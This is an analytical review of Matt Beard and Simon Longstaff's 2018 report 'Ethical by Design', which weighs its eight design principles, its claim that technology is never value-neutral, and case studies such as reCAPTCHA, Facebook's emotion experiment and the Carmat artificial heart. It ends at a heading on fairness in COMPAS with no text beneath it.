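# Matt Beard and Simon Longstaff's "Ethical by Design: Principles for Good Technology"

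## What the report is, who it is for and how it is built

*Ethical by Design: Principles for Good Technology* is a report by the philosophers Matt Beard and Simon Longstaff about how to tell good technology from bad at the design stage. The Ethics Centre, a not-for-profit organisation in Sydney, published it in 2018. It sets out eight principles, and the one that governs the rest is that people should not build something just because they can. Beard and Longstaff intend the principles for every kind of artefact, by which they mean anything people make and use to serve a goal. Their examples include algorithms, synthetic biology, weapons and wheelbarrows.

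Beard came to the subject from military ethics, having published on the ethics of military technology and advised the Australian Army on it. He was a Fellow of the Centre when he wrote *The new rules of ethical design in tech* for the software company Atlassian. Longstaff had been the Centre's executive director since 1991. Beard's background shows in a case study on "killer robots" and in the closing argument about how to educate designers, much of which relies on an anecdote about a marine in Vietnam.

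The report was published in 2018, though citations often date it to 2019. The download page, The Ethics Centre's *Ethical by Design* (2018), is dated September 2018, and on 23 November of that year the Centre called the document "a new report" in an article, *With great power comes great responsibility* (2018). The press release for the 2026 edition, *Introducing Ethical by Design* (2026), also gives 2018 as the year the principles were first published. The later date probably comes from the web address of the widely linked file, which is in a folder for March 2019. The suggested citation on the back page has the right year but gives the same document a different title, *Ethical Principles for Technology*.

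Beard and Longstaff write that their main aim is to guide design "when the ethical issues aren't obvious". They think nuclear power and autonomous weapons already get some of the best ethical thinking. The scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, knew they faced a moral choice. Beard and Longstaff see a greater risk in teams who never notice an ethical question. So they write for working designers, and tell impatient ones to start at the principles and read backwards. They also write for people inside companies who need to answer colleagues' objections, and for regulators, to whom they leave some open questions, such as which principles the law should make compulsory. AI is one of many technologies covered, and appears in some of the case studies alongside an artificial heart and a line of swimwear with a label warning customers not to wear it in water.

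### Principles in place of rules

*Ethical by Design* does not list permitted designs, for two reasons. First, Beard and Longstaff think rules would take responsibility away from designers, because people who follow rules learn to comply. They want designers to decide for themselves and answer for their decisions. Second, they think no single technique will put a principle into effect in both a household appliance and a piece of biotechnology, and that the people who build these things know the available techniques better than ethicists do. For example, they say that what an off-switch would look like in synthetic biology is a technical question for specialists to answer.

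In return, Beard and Longstaff want designers to show publicly how a design gives effect to each principle. The demonstration must cover all the relevant principles, make sense to a reasonable, informed outsider, be checkable by a third party, and be available to anyone with an interest in the artefact. A designer who thinks a principle does not apply must still explain why, under the standard "if not, why not, and what else?" Beard and Longstaff also sketch a larger scheme in which designers would submit their evidence, an independent body would check it (a step called assurance), and the product would then carry a mark when it went on sale.

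This is in tension with the first of their reasons. An assurer needs criteria, and designers will work to them, which is more or less the compliance culture that Beard and Longstaff hoped to avoid. In a November 2018 article, the Ethics Centre even described the principles as "lines they will never cross", which are hard to distinguish from rules. The practical reason is more convincing, because an assurer can insist on seeing how a gene-edited organism would be contained without telling the biologists how to contain it.

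### The parts in order

After its introduction, "Ethical by Design" gives short accounts of six ethical theories, followed by a chapter on what technology is. Beard and Longstaff treat technology both as a stock of artefacts and as a way of thinking, which they call techno-logic, in which the world is something to measure, control and use. They then challenge four "myths" that keep ethics out of design, the first being that technology is value-neutral.

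The next chapter sets up a framework with three terms. Purpose is the reason a thing exists. Values identify what is good, the things that people strive for and protect. Principles identify what is right, and so limit how anyone may pursue the good. Beard and Longstaff prescribe only the principles, which therefore serve as the universal standard. They decline to say which values technology should serve, since medical and military equipment will serve different ones. They also hold that a designer cannot settle an artefact's purpose in advance, because users help decide what it is for.

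The principles fill about half of the report's 120 or so pages. Each of the seven numbered principles has an explanation, rules of thumb, questions for the design team, suggested solutions and a case study. The governing principle has two pages, which include a line from *Jurassic Park* but no case study.

The last pages cover the framework's limits and the work that remains. Beard and Longstaff point out that doctors still commit malpractice despite clear guidelines and plenty of case studies, so designers will need an education that makes them care about the principles. Technology companies also have ordinary corporate duties, such as paying tax and decent wages, that no design framework covers. The report then lists future projects, including ways to measure harm, licence agreements that people can read, and recommendations on crash scenarios for driverless cars.

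### Six theories and one method

Beard and Longstaff could have left the philosophy out. They put it in because they ask designers to show their working and think that they should do the same. The six theories, as they present them, are these:

- Consequentialists judge an act by its outcomes alone and give everyone's interests equal weight.
- Deontologists hold that people have duties whatever the outcome. For Immanuel Kant, the best known of them, persons have a dignity that forbids anyone to treat them as tools.
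- Teleologists, following Aristotle, ask what a thing is ultimately for and judge it by that. The end for human beings is to flourish.
- Virtue ethicists ask what a choice will do to the character of the person who makes it.
- Existentialists hold that people are radically free and therefore radically responsible, and they count it as bad faith to push a hard choice onto somebody else.
- Contractualists hold that power is legitimate only if the people subject to it consent. Beard and Longstaff extend the idea from states to companies.

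The six theories don't all address the same question. Consequentialists and deontologists can disagree directly about whether an act is right, but contractualism, as the report presents it, concerns when a government or company may hold power at all, and existentialism concerns taking responsibility for one's choices. This makes the theories easy to use side by side as prompts. Beard and Longstaff recommend them partly because a designer who ignores one or more of them is likely to have blind spots.

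"Ethical by Design" gets from six theories to one set of principles through reflective equilibrium, the political philosopher John Rawls's name for adjusting moral judgements and theories against each other until they are consistent. One of the report's examples shows how this might work. In 2014 researchers published a study in which they had altered Facebook users' news feeds to see whether the users' moods would change. Someone who believes that only outcomes matter might have to approve of the study if its findings were useful enough, but may also feel sure that it was wrong to experiment on people who hadn't been screened for mental health problems. They can resolve the conflict by qualifying the theory or dropping the judgement. They then test the result against other cases, making further changes until their theory and judgements are consistent.

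Beard and Longstaff keep one belief out of this process, their starting premise that humanity and human beings have value and deserve care and respect "no matter the cost". They do not argue for it. They note that philosophers disagree about why humanity matters in this special way, with some pointing to conscience and others to dignity. They also accept that some people will reject the premise altogether.

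### What every reasonable person should accept

Beard and Longstaff nevertheless argue that every reasonable person should be comfortable adopting their conclusions. Their method, reflective equilibrium, cannot support this claim because it produces consistency, and two people who start from different convictions can each reach a consistent position and still disagree. Beard and Longstaff partly concede this when they write that a well-made equilibrium will appeal to many people "and sometimes all".

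The premise makes things worse, because the phrase "no matter the cost" rules out consequentialism, one of the six theories. Consequentialists count every cost and think a large enough one can outweigh anything. Beard and Longstaff also conclude that no amount of good can justify a technology that fails any one of their principles. A deontologist will accept this, but a consequentialist won't, and the paper doesn't explain why she is wrong. Beard and Longstaff arrange six phrases, one for each theory, in a ring around the words "reflective equilibrium", but they never work through a case in which one theory forces a change in another, so readers can't check how they balanced the theories.

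Beard and Longstaff could reasonably reply that people who disagree about the foundations of ethics often agree on mid-level principles, such as that a seller should be honest about what a product can do. They make a related point that the golden rule can connect different schools of thought, but they add that it can do so because it doesn't tell people how they should want to be treated. More general principles are easier to agree on but leave more to dispute when someone applies them, and Beard and Longstaff leave the application to designers. Their method therefore supports a weaker claim, that people with quite different moral outlooks could accept the principles as a starting point. That would fit their invitation to readers to challenge and improve the report.

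### Bednar's experiments with several theories

Whether or not several theories produce agreement, experiments can test whether they help designers to notice things. Kathrin Bednar, a researcher in information systems at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, ran a study on this over two semesters. She was not testing Beard and Longstaff's report, which uses six theories. She used three: utilitarianism (a form of consequentialism), virtue ethics and deontology.

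Bednar and Spiekermann (2023), in *The Power of Ethics*, describe how 71 master's students each planned a product twice, several weeks apart. First, after about six hours of lectures, they drew up a product roadmap, the plan of future features that many companies use, by considering technical trends, competitors and what users might need. Then they had six hours of teaching on the three theories and went over the same product three more times. They listed benefits and harms for everyone affected, then effects on people's virtues and vices, then personal maxims that the product might undermine or ought to foster. Twelve students worked on an app for bicycle couriers, 24 on a smart teddy bear, and 35, in 18 teams, on a telemedicine system. The researchers counted an idea only the first time a participant had it, so the ethics figures below are in addition to the roadmap figures.

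| Average per participant or team | Product roadmap | Ethics task |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that relate to a value | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Possible adverse effects | 0 | 10.0 |
| Groups of people considered | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Classes of value covered | 2.1 | 4.3 |

The kinds of value ideas also changed. Technical values such as ease of use fell from 61.9% of the value ideas in the roadmaps to 4.7% in the ethics task, while values that concern the individual, such as control or free time, rose from 18.9% to 51.0%. Utilitarianism produced about nine new value ideas on average, virtue ethics about six and deontology two or three, but virtue ethics accounted for 44 of the 47 virtues that anyone mentioned. It prompts questions that a list of harms and benefits tends to miss, such as whether people will become less patient once they can always reach a doctor online. These results are decent support for what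 Beard and Longstaff say about blind spots.

None of the three theories led students to think much about the environment. Environmental values made up 1.1% of the value ideas in the ethics task and did not appear in the roadmaps at all. Bednar and Spiekermann remark that students could have considered the electronic waste from a smart toy or the emissions from all the AI functions they had planned. The researchers cannot tell whether the theories or the instructions they gave students were to blame. Either way, the omission is an argument for writing some concerns down in advance, as Beard and Longstaff do when they name ecosystems among the things that designers must not treat as tools.

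The size of the effect is harder to trust. All the participants were students, and they all did the roadmap first. They were explicitly asked for harms in the ethics task but not in the roadmap task, so the contrast between none and ten shows rather little about ethical theory. The study had no group that was simply told to write down everything that could go wrong, and such a group might have done as well. Deontology also always came last, after participants had already used many of their ideas on the other two theories.

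After this analysis, the students had to decide whether to invest in the product. In her dissertation, *Bridging ethics and technology design*, Bednar (2023) found that they largely ignored the critical arguments they had written down themselves. She takes this as a sign of bias in favour of new technology. This finding supports the independent check that Beard and Longstaff ask for, since people who have found the harms in a product may still approve it.

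## The argument that technology is never value-neutral

Of the four "myths" that Beard and Longstaff want to clear away, the one that worries them most is that technology is value-neutral, so that people can judge how someone uses a tool but never the tool itself. They trace this belief to technological instrumentalism, the view that technology is a mere tool, and illustrate it with the slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people". Instrumentalists point out that a gun has no motives and makes no choices. Beard and Longstaff agree, but they deny that neutrality follows. Their argument goes roughly like this:

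1. Artefacts mediate between people and the world, which means that they change what people notice and what they can do. Someone holding a gun sees potential targets and has a new option, which is to shoot.
2. Anyone who makes an artefact implies that something is good, or at least acceptable. Gun makers imply that it is sometimes acceptable to kill. The inventors of the car treated freedom of movement as good, and the inventors of the printing press did the same for the spread of information.
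3. Artefacts come out of techno-logic and reinforce it, so that people start to see every problem as one that the right invention would fix.
4. Technology is therefore not value-neutral.

The idea of techno-logic comes from Martin Heidegger and Jacques Ellul, twentieth-century philosophers who held that technology is fundamentally a way of thinking. Heidegger was less afraid of lethal machines than of people losing any other way to see the world. One of the report's examples of this thinking is the Gatling gun, once the deadliest weapon in the world. Its inventor responded to the horror of war by trying to build a better gun, which he meant to reduce casualties.

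### How a bench becomes a bed

Beard and Longstaff use the idea of an affordance to explain how design influences behaviour. An affordance is a feature of an artefact that makes some action easier, harder, necessary or impossible. Jenny Davis and James Chouinard sorted affordances into six kinds in a 2016 paper, *Theorizing Affordances*, and *Ethical by Design* gives an example of each. The names of the six kinds are figurative and don't imply that artefacts want anything.

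| Affordance | Effect on the user | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Suggests one action and leaves others open | A doorbell, though visitors can still knock |
| Demand | Makes an action necessary | A cash machine that needs a PIN |
| Encouragement | Favours one action over others | A chair with lumbar support, which favours good posture |
| Discouragement | Makes an action take extra effort | An unsubscribe link in small, hard-to-find text |
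| Refusal | Prevents an action | A password that keeps out people who don't have it |
| Allowance | Leaves the choice alone | A car that people can drive at many speeds |

The argument also draws on postphenomenology, a school of philosophy that studies technology through the relationships between artefacts and their users. The philosopher Nolen Gertz explains it with a fork. A child who meets a fork for the first time may throw it, chew it or drum with it, and only later learns that forks are for eating. Gertz thinks none of these uses is the morally correct one and the fork has no purpose until somebody uses it.

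Beard and Longstaff accept that users help decide what an artefact is for, but add that its design limits their choices. They describe this as a cycle with three stages. First, designers propose an artefact and build their intentions into its features. At the mediation stage, a user encounters those features and works out what they allow. At the purposing stage, the user decides what the artefact is for and acts on that decision, which sometimes prompts a new design.

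The report mentions a park bench but doesn't take it through the whole cycle, which it fits well. A designer wants visitors to have somewhere to rest and proposes a long, flat seat at knee height. A homeless man who finds it at night doesn't know what the designer intended, but he can see that the seat is off the ground and long enough to lie on. In Davis and Chouinard's terms, the bench encourages sitting and allows lying down. He uses it as a bed. The council responds with a new proposal, a bench with high bars between the seats. This one still encourages sitting but refuses lying down, so he sleeps on the ground or goes somewhere else.

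Beard and Longstaff use the bench to warn designers against treating an object's purpose as settled. A council that thinks benches are simply for sitting can dismiss sleeping as misuse and never ask whether the bars are fair. This is a good practical point, but the theory is less consistent. The report describes affordances as sometimes outside the designer's control and then, on the same page, as a manifestation of the designer's intentions. Beard puts it better in his article for Atlassian, where he says affordances exist whether or not designers intend them.

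### Does influence amount to a value?

The first step of the argument is sound, but the gun is not the best example of it because people's experiences with guns differ so much. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Boaz Miller recalls that the M-16 he carried for about three years of non-combat military service felt like a heavy broomstick. He contrasts this with Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx and felt like a superhero.

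A prenatal ultrasound scan is a more convincing example. Peter-Paul Verbeek (2014), in *Some Misunderstandings About the Moral Significance of Technology*, points out that a scan presents the unborn child as a possible patient, and so gives the parents a choice about whether to continue the pregnancy. The parents still make that choice themselves, but once such tests exist, even declining one is a moral decision.

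Even if an object influences people's choices, that doesn't show that it carries a value. James Gibson, the psychologist who coined the word "affordance", applied it to natural things too, such as a cliff people can fall off or a ledge they can sit on. A fallen log of the right height influences a tired walker much as a bench does. So either the log carries values too, or the bench's values depend on something more than its influence.

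The most obvious source of a value judgement in the bench is somebody's reason for making it, which is the argument's second step, but that judgement seems to belong to the maker. A gunsmith might make a rifle because she approves of killing in self-defence, because she likes target shooting, or because the job pays well, and the rifle could be identical in each case. Techno-logic doesn't show that the object itself contains a value judgement. It may be widespread, and Gatling may have fallen for it when he invented his gun, but a habit of mind can be common in a society without being present in every object made there.

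The idea that purpose emerges in use also creates a problem for the argument. Beard and Longstaff write that implicit values are embedded in, or implied by, an artefact's purpose and design. If an artefact has no settled purpose until someone uses it, then any value that depends on its purpose also depends on the user, which is close to the instrumentalist view. Only values that depend on the design itself escape this problem, because design features such as the bars on the bench are there before anyone uses the artefact.

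Beard and Longstaff call neutrality a myth, but they say only that it is "difficult to think of" a technology free of value judgement, and elsewhere that "most – if not all" technologies carry implicit values. Their difficulty in thinking of a counterexample is weak evidence that none exists.

Beard and Longstaff also define one of the six affordances, allowance, as neutral. This is compatible with the claim that technology is never value-neutral, because an artefact can be neutral about one choice and not about others. For example, a car that leaves the speed to the driver still serves freedom of movement. (The car is a doubtful example of allowance, since engine noise and a speedometer surely affect how fast people drive.) But defining allowance as neutral conflicts with their statement that each of these mediations carries value-based claims. If some mediations are neutral, mediation alone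 cannot establish that every artefact carries a value.

### Pitt's defence of neutrality

According to the report, very few scholars now defend the instrumental view. Heyndels (2023) likewise finds explicit defences of neutrality rare, and names the philosopher Joseph Pitt as the clear exception. Outside philosophy, the belief that technology is neutral persists. The science writer Philip Ball, in *The dangerous myth of 'neutral' technology*, calls it "disturbingly resilient".

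Pitt's main defence is a 2014 chapter called "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". He takes a value to be someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, of a kind that motivates action. Artefacts don't endorse anything, and Pitt challenges anyone who insists that they contain values to show where those values are.

Pitt's test case is a set of low bridges over the parkways on Long Island. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued that the planner Robert Moses built them low to stop buses, and therefore many Black New Yorkers, from reaching the beaches. Historians dispute this account, but Pitt's objection would stand even if it were true. The drawings for a bridge contain many numbers, and he asks how anyone could tell that the clearance height is a value while the depth of the roadbed is not. He also asks whose values a football stadium would contain, when the university president sees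 prestige in it and the players see a route to a professional career.

Pitt has a second argument that I think is stronger than the demand to point at a value.

All human decisions involve values, because people have to decide which risks to accept. An engineer who picks a cheaper way to cast a concrete ceiling has weighed cost against safety. If that is enough to make the ceiling value-laden, then calling it value-laden is true but trivial, since it means only that people made decisions. Pitt could therefore accept the second step of the report's argument and still deny that it shows anything about artefacts.

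Miller replies to both arguments. He says a value can be present without being visible, and often works better that way. Few people who sit on a divided bench notice that the bars keep others from sleeping there. Investigators can still find such values by asking what a feature is for. Miller proposes that an artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, if certain physical features are necessary to perform that function well, and if nothing else reasonably justifies those features. This answers Pitt's question about the bridge drawings, because ordinary engineering reasons justify a roadbed's depth but may not justify an unusually low clearance. The test is less decisive about the bench, because the bars can double as armrests that help older people stand up. Where that reasonably justifies the bars, the test doesn't settle whether the bench embodies a value.

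Miller answers the triviality objection by arguing that artefacts last. Attitudes to race in America changed a great deal after Moses built his bridges, but the bridges stayed where they were. Similarly, the New York subway's builders could have made it accessible to disabled people at the start, but doing so now would mean digging up much of the system. This is a good reason to take design decisions more seriously than decisions that are easy to reverse. It doesn't quite defeat Pitt, who could say that the effect of a decision lasts but the values were only ever in the people who made it.

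### Two accounts of how an artefact could carry a value

In *Can Technology Embody Values?*, Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes (2014) give a more exact account than the report does. Their account concerns final values, which are things that are good for their own sake, such as safety. An artefact embodies a final value if its designed properties can contribute to that value in suitable circumstances, and can do so because its designers aimed at it. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers design it to keep people safe from floods. An ordinary knife does not embody health, because its function is to cut, even though cutting bread may help to keep someone healthy.

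They also separate the value that designers intend from the value that the artefact embodies and the value that people realise when they use it. This distinction removes much of the imprecision in the report's cycle. Intended value belongs to the proposal, embodied value to the features that the user meets, and realised value to the purposing stage. A speed bump embodies traffic safety even if someone installs it on a racetrack to make the driving harder. The Gatling gun's inventor intended it to save lives, but if the gun had no real capacity to do so, it never embodied that value.

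Van de Poel and Kroes reject neutrality, but they argue only that artefacts can embody values, and they say explicitly that not all do. They give the knife and the hygrometer as examples of artefacts that don't embody the final values they may serve, even though a museum might use a hygrometer to protect paintings. Their account therefore supports the report's practical advice well, but it gives little support to the claim that technology is never value-neutral.

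Michael Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, objects to the view that an artefact's values depend partly on its designers' intentions. Nobody can see an intention, and the same design choice can have many motives. A designer might choose wood because it is cheap, local or pleasant to touch. If a second manufacturer copies a product exactly but with different aims, the two identical objects could embody different values, which seems odd. The view also fixes an artefact's value at its creation, although people later adapt things for new uses, such as playing religious sermons on portable cassette players.

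Klenk relies on affordances instead. An artefact embodies a value if, in given conditions, it gives some group of people an ability that there is reason to welcome or oppose. An AK-47 makes it easy to kill, and there is reason to oppose that, so the rifle is morally bad whatever its designer intended. The rifle doesn't have to be in use, because people have the ability to kill with it either way. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) takes the same general approach. The paper identifies the main attraction as being able to treat affordances as morally significant without attributing intentions or agency to a machine.

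Klenk's account is the best available support for a claim as broad as the report's, but it makes that claim less informative. Klenk accepts that a single artefact has a vast number of affordances and so, it seems, a vast number of values. A kitchen knife lets people prepare food and also lets them stab each other. Hardly anything is neutral on this view, so we learn very little from being told that a knife is value-laden. Someone still has to work out which abilities matter most and how likely people are to use them, and an instrumentalist could do that too. Klenk's conditions also don't mention design, so it is unclear why a sharp stone would not count as value-laden.

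Philosophers have not settled the matter. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025), in *The Ethics of Technology*, revisit an exchange between Pitt and David Morrow about values and moral responsibility, and describe the moral status of technology as long contested. The defensible conclusion is that many artefacts carry values in a sense that matters, and that designers often fail to notice them. This is enough for Beard and Longstaff's argument, because a designer has reason to check a product for hidden values if it might well have some, even if a few products have none.

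### Who is to blame

Beard and Longstaff argue that artefacts carry values, but they don't blame artefacts when things go wrong. They say that a machine can be causally responsible for a harm but never morally responsible, because moral responsibility requires the ability to have acted otherwise. In their view, a technology could acquire it only with more than human-level intelligence and all the other characteristics of humanity, including conscience and mortality. They don't explain why mortality should matter, or why a machine would need more intelligence than the people we already hold responsible.

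Beard and Longstaff are right that blaming machines can let people avoid responsibility. They cite Hannah Arendt's "banality of evil", her phrase for how people do terrible things by failing to think about their part in them, and warn that small teams working on isolated components can fall into the same habit. But believing that technology is neutral can let people avoid responsibility just as easily. Miller quotes Albert Speer, the Nazi armaments minister, who admitted that he had exploited technicians' devotion to their work and that the apparent neutrality of technology had left them without scruples.

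"Ethical by Design" goes too far in the other direction when it discusses guns. It calls the killer a "red herring", but two pages later it says that whenever people use technology wrongfully, a person is to blame. These statements are compatible only if the first is about judging the gun and the second is about judging the killer. The report should have said so, especially since it leaves open exactly how responsible designers are.

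### Whether anyone can stop

The next myth is that nobody can halt technology. One version is that progress is inevitable. Beard and Longstaff reply that if gene editing ever leads to a genetically superior class, it will do so through a series of human choices, each of which could have gone differently. The other version is that somebody will build a technology and profit from it, so it may as well be me. They answer that everyone's loved ones will die eventually, but this doesn't justify killing them for money.

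The analogy isn't close. Killing someone takes years from their life, whereas the developer's excuse is that holding back would change nothing. Sometimes that excuse is false, and even when it is true, it may not justify taking part. The harder problem is coordination. Each company may be free to stop but unable to make the others stop, and pointing out that everyone has free will does not solve this.

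Beard and Longstaff also suggest that fatalism about technology could make people behave worse, and cite psychological research on belief in free will. In the best-known study, Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler (2008) found in two experiments, with 30 and 122 students, that those who read material arguing against free will cheated more on tests afterwards. The evidence has since weakened considerably. Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues (2020), in *Does Encouraging a Belief in Determinism Increase Cheating?*, tried to replicate the result in five studies with about 2,500 participants in total, and largely failed.

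Oliver Genschow and colleagues (2022) then combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*. They found that such material reduces belief in free will by about 0.29 standard deviations. After correcting for small samples and publication bias, they found little evidence that the weaker belief changes how people behave. The report's other study, on job performance, measured an association, so it cannot show that belief in free will makes people work better. None of this research was about technology. Someone can think that AI or gene editing is unstoppable and still believe that she chooses freely whether to cheat on a test. The report's case against fatalism would be stronger without these studies.

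### Whether ethics can wait

The last myth is that ethical questions can wait until after the technology exists. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 2015 that bioethicists should "get out of the way" of research, because people die when life-saving treatments are delayed. Beard and Longstaff concede this, but reply that the strongest protection against a harmful technology is that it doesn't exist, and that this protection disappears once somebody builds it. Developers therefore face a double bind, because they risk either releasing something harmful or holding back something that would have helped people.

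Beard and Longstaff want designers to prepare for this by adopting an ethical framework in advance. That should reduce some delays, since a team that considers safety from the start may not have to redesign the product later. But adopting a framework doesn't settle how long a promising treatment should wait while someone investigates a remote risk. Their argument is strongest where mistakes are hard to undo, as with an engineered organism that can spread by itself. Pinker's complaint about the harm caused by delay has more force when a maker can withdraw or repair the product.

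## The eight principles and how a designer applies them

Before the principles, Beard and Longstaff offer a quicker test of three questions. Does the artefact serve an unjust goal, like the collars that kept enslaved people from escaping? Does it serve a decent goal by unjust means, like surveillance that protects people by invading their privacy? Could it have harmful effects that its makers didn't intend? They added the last question because of controversies such as Cambridge Analytica, where outsiders used Facebook to manipulate its users for political ends and Facebook claimed it had not predicted this.

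Beard and Longstaff apply the test to the Facebook study that Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For one week in January 2012, the researchers altered the news feeds of 689,003 people. Some users saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and others saw fewer negative ones, while control groups lost posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in what the users wrote. Users who saw fewer positive posts cut their use of positive words by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. That effect was 0.02 standard deviations, and the smallest in the study was 0.001. Kramer and colleagues anticipated the objection that such effects were too small to matter, arguing that even the smallest would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook.

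Beard and Longstaff find fault with the study on all three questions. They think its goal was doubtful, because most societies value self-determination. They object to the means because nobody screened the users' mental health, debriefed them or offered them support. They also think the unintended effects could have included self-harm and suicide. This last criticism is speculative. A few users could have been badly affected even with an average effect close to zero, but Beard and Longstaff give no evidence that any were.

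The objection to the means is stronger, though Beard and Longstaff leave out its most obvious part, consent. The researchers had treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, wrote that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of getting informed consent and letting people opt out. A team could work through the three questions conscientiously and still overlook consent, which is a good reason to have more specific principles as well.

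### Whether to build, and whom the design uses

The governing principle, "ought before can", plays on the philosophical maxim "ought implies can", which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Beard and Longstaff want a team to ask why it wants an artefact before it asks whether it can build one. The principle governs the others because it puts ethics ahead of every other consideration, including profit and technical brilliance. It doesn't specify which artefacts are wrong, so designers need the seven numbered principles to work that out.

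Non-instrumentalism forbids designs that treat people as mere parts of a machine. Despite its name, it isn't the opposite of technological instrumentalism. The principle comes from Kant, who held that things with a price can be exchanged for something of equal value but people cannot. Beard and Longstaff extend the protection to ecosystems, political communities and some animals. They suggest, for example, that it might be wrong to dam the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which has the same legal rights as a person.

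Their case study is reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from software. Users typed out hard-to-read words or picked the pictures with a lion in them, and most didn't know that their answers were training AI. Beard and Longstaff suggest that Google could have told users this and let them opt out. That would remove the concealment, but a user who knows and agrees still does the same work for the machine, so the remedy satisfies the principle only because the principle includes the word "merely". Elsewhere they write that people must be the beneficiaries of a design and not elements of it. Taken literally, that would rule out any system that learns from willing volunteers, so the version with "merely" is more plausible.

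Under the principle of self-determination, designers should maximise the freedom of everyone their design affects, including people who never chose to use it. In 2016 the mobile game Pokémon Go sent crowds of players to real landmarks, where they disrupted traffic, businesses and religious services. Property owners could have a site removed, but only after supplying proof of ownership, photographs and the site's latitude and longitude. Beard and Longstaff would have preferred the company to ask owners before including their sites in the game.

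They are more permissive about nudges, which are design choices that steer people's decisions, often without their noticing. A video service that starts the next episode automatically is one example. Every design frames people's choices somehow, so they don't think designers could avoid nudging altogether. Instead they offer four guidelines. A nudge should:

- counteract irrational influences such as bias,
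- encourage virtue,
- help people to follow their own plan of life,
- benefit the person nudged and not the designer.

Beard and Longstaff don't say whether a nudge has to meet all four guidelines. Their example of a good nudge, toward organ donation, encourages generosity but mainly benefits a stranger. It therefore fails the last guideline, unless becoming more generous counts as a benefit to the donor.

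### Who answers for what

The principle of responsibility tells designers to "anticipate and design for all possible uses". Beard and Longstaff don't hold designers to account for everything that follows, and they divide responsibility like this:

| Who is responsible | For what |
|---|---|
| Designers | The intended purpose, the values in the design, nudges, affordances, and how easily people can put the artefact to other uses |
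| Users | How they respond to the affordances, wrongful purposes they knowingly accept, new uses they find, and most effects on their own lives |
| Both | Products that designers make because the market demands them, and harm to non-users |

The division of responsibility is sensible in outline but hard to apply. Beard and Longstaff say a designer isn't responsible when a video game is so compelling that a player misses a job interview, but they make an exception for designers who set out to influence people subconsciously. The game's designer may well have made it that compelling on purpose, in which case the exception covers the video game example too.

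Designers should also keep improving a product after release, and fix or recall it if it causes unexpected harm. If they can no longer look after it, they should hand it over to somebody who can. Failing that, they should warn users, as lifeguards warn swimmers when a beach is unpatrolled, or shut it down.

The case study here is "killer robots", weapons that could take lethal action without a human decision. Beard and Longstaff accept that such weapons might reduce both military and civilian deaths, but they worry about an "accountability gap", since it may be unclear who should answer for a wrongful killing. They say the gap could be closed by having a person make the final decision or by not building the weapons at all. The first option makes it clear whom to blame, but unless that person has enough time and information to refuse, they would be blamed for a decision that no one really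 controlled.

### Doing good, and for whom

Under the principle of net benefit, an artefact must do demonstrable good, and its designers must reduce whatever harm it does. Beard and Longstaff list eight kinds of benefit, ranging from human wellbeing and the state of the environment to "inspiring wonder and hope for the future". They accept unavoidable harm only under the conditions of what philosophers call double effect:

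- The designers intend only the good outcome.
- The good outweighs the harm.
- The harm is not the means of achieving the good.
- The chosen means are not wrong in themselves.
- The designers have reduced the harm as far as they can without undermining the good.

A vaccine that occasionally causes a fever could meet these conditions, but a security system that catches criminals by reading everyone's messages could not, because it achieves its good by invading privacy. The conditions are less helpful when nobody foresees the harm, as when Australian pest-control research in 2001 accidentally produced a much deadlier mousepox virus. For such cases, Beard and Longstaff recommend containment and having an antidote before release.

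Fairness means treating like cases alike and different cases differently. The difficult part is deciding which differences between people are relevant. Designers must be able to justify any difference in how a product treats different groups, and people must have a way to complain to someone impartial. Beard and Longstaff also want those who benefit from a risky technology to bear its risks.

Accessibility starts from the assumption that everyone has an equal right to use any technology, although other considerations, such as intellectual property or the risk of abuse, can override it. Designers should therefore stop dismissing people as "edge cases". Beard and Longstaff's example is an artificial heart made by the French company Carmat. Motherboard reported that it fitted 86% of men but only about 20% of women, because women tend to have smaller chests. They praise Carmat for being candid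 about its limits and ask it to keep looking for a smaller design.

Later accounts differ on how well the heart fits women. In a 2021 Medical Xpress report on the first woman to receive one, a transplant surgeon called it compact enough for smaller chests, which are more common in women. A University of Michigan teaching case describes a large, heavy device that "primarily fits adult male patients".

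The last principle, purpose, requires designers to address a genuine problem with a product that works, and to be honest about what it can do. Beard and Longstaff consider effectiveness an ethical matter because people rely on technology to carry out their choices. They compare a product that doesn't work to an election official who fails to read someone's vote. Their example is swimwear that turns transparent in water, which they doubt would have sold if every buyer had known. They also say that technology cannot be justified if it aims at neutrality and offers nothing to the common good. This standard is demanding, but their list of benefits is broad enough that a harmless toy would probably meet it.

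### Proving it to an outsider

Beard and Longstaff put the burden of proof on designers, who must give a public demonstration that is understandable, assurable, accessible and complete. For the Carmat heart, the company would have to explain the device's size in a way an informed outsider could follow, let a third party check the figures on whom it fits, and ensure that the women the device excludes could read the explanation. It would also have to address the other principles, for example by explaining how it weighed the benefits against the risk of the device failing.

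Under the standard "if not, why not, and what else?", Carmat might explain that its pump won't work in a smaller casing. That would answer "why not", but Carmat would still have to give evidence of other measures, such as research into a different pump. The standard is useful because it stops a team from treating a technical obstacle as the end of its obligations.

Beard and Longstaff also set limits on publicity. They don't want designers to publish how to defeat their own safeguards, and they would let an authorised independent body review classified technology in place of the public.

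Beard and Longstaff only sketch their scheme for independent assurance and a market mark. They don't say who would run it or pay for it, or what would happen when a company changed a product that already had the mark. The last gap matters most because, by their own account, users help decide what an artefact is for after its release. A single check before launch can't cover uses nobody has found yet, so an assurer would have to renew the mark after major updates or when serious new uses appear.

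### Two kinds of fairness in COMPAS

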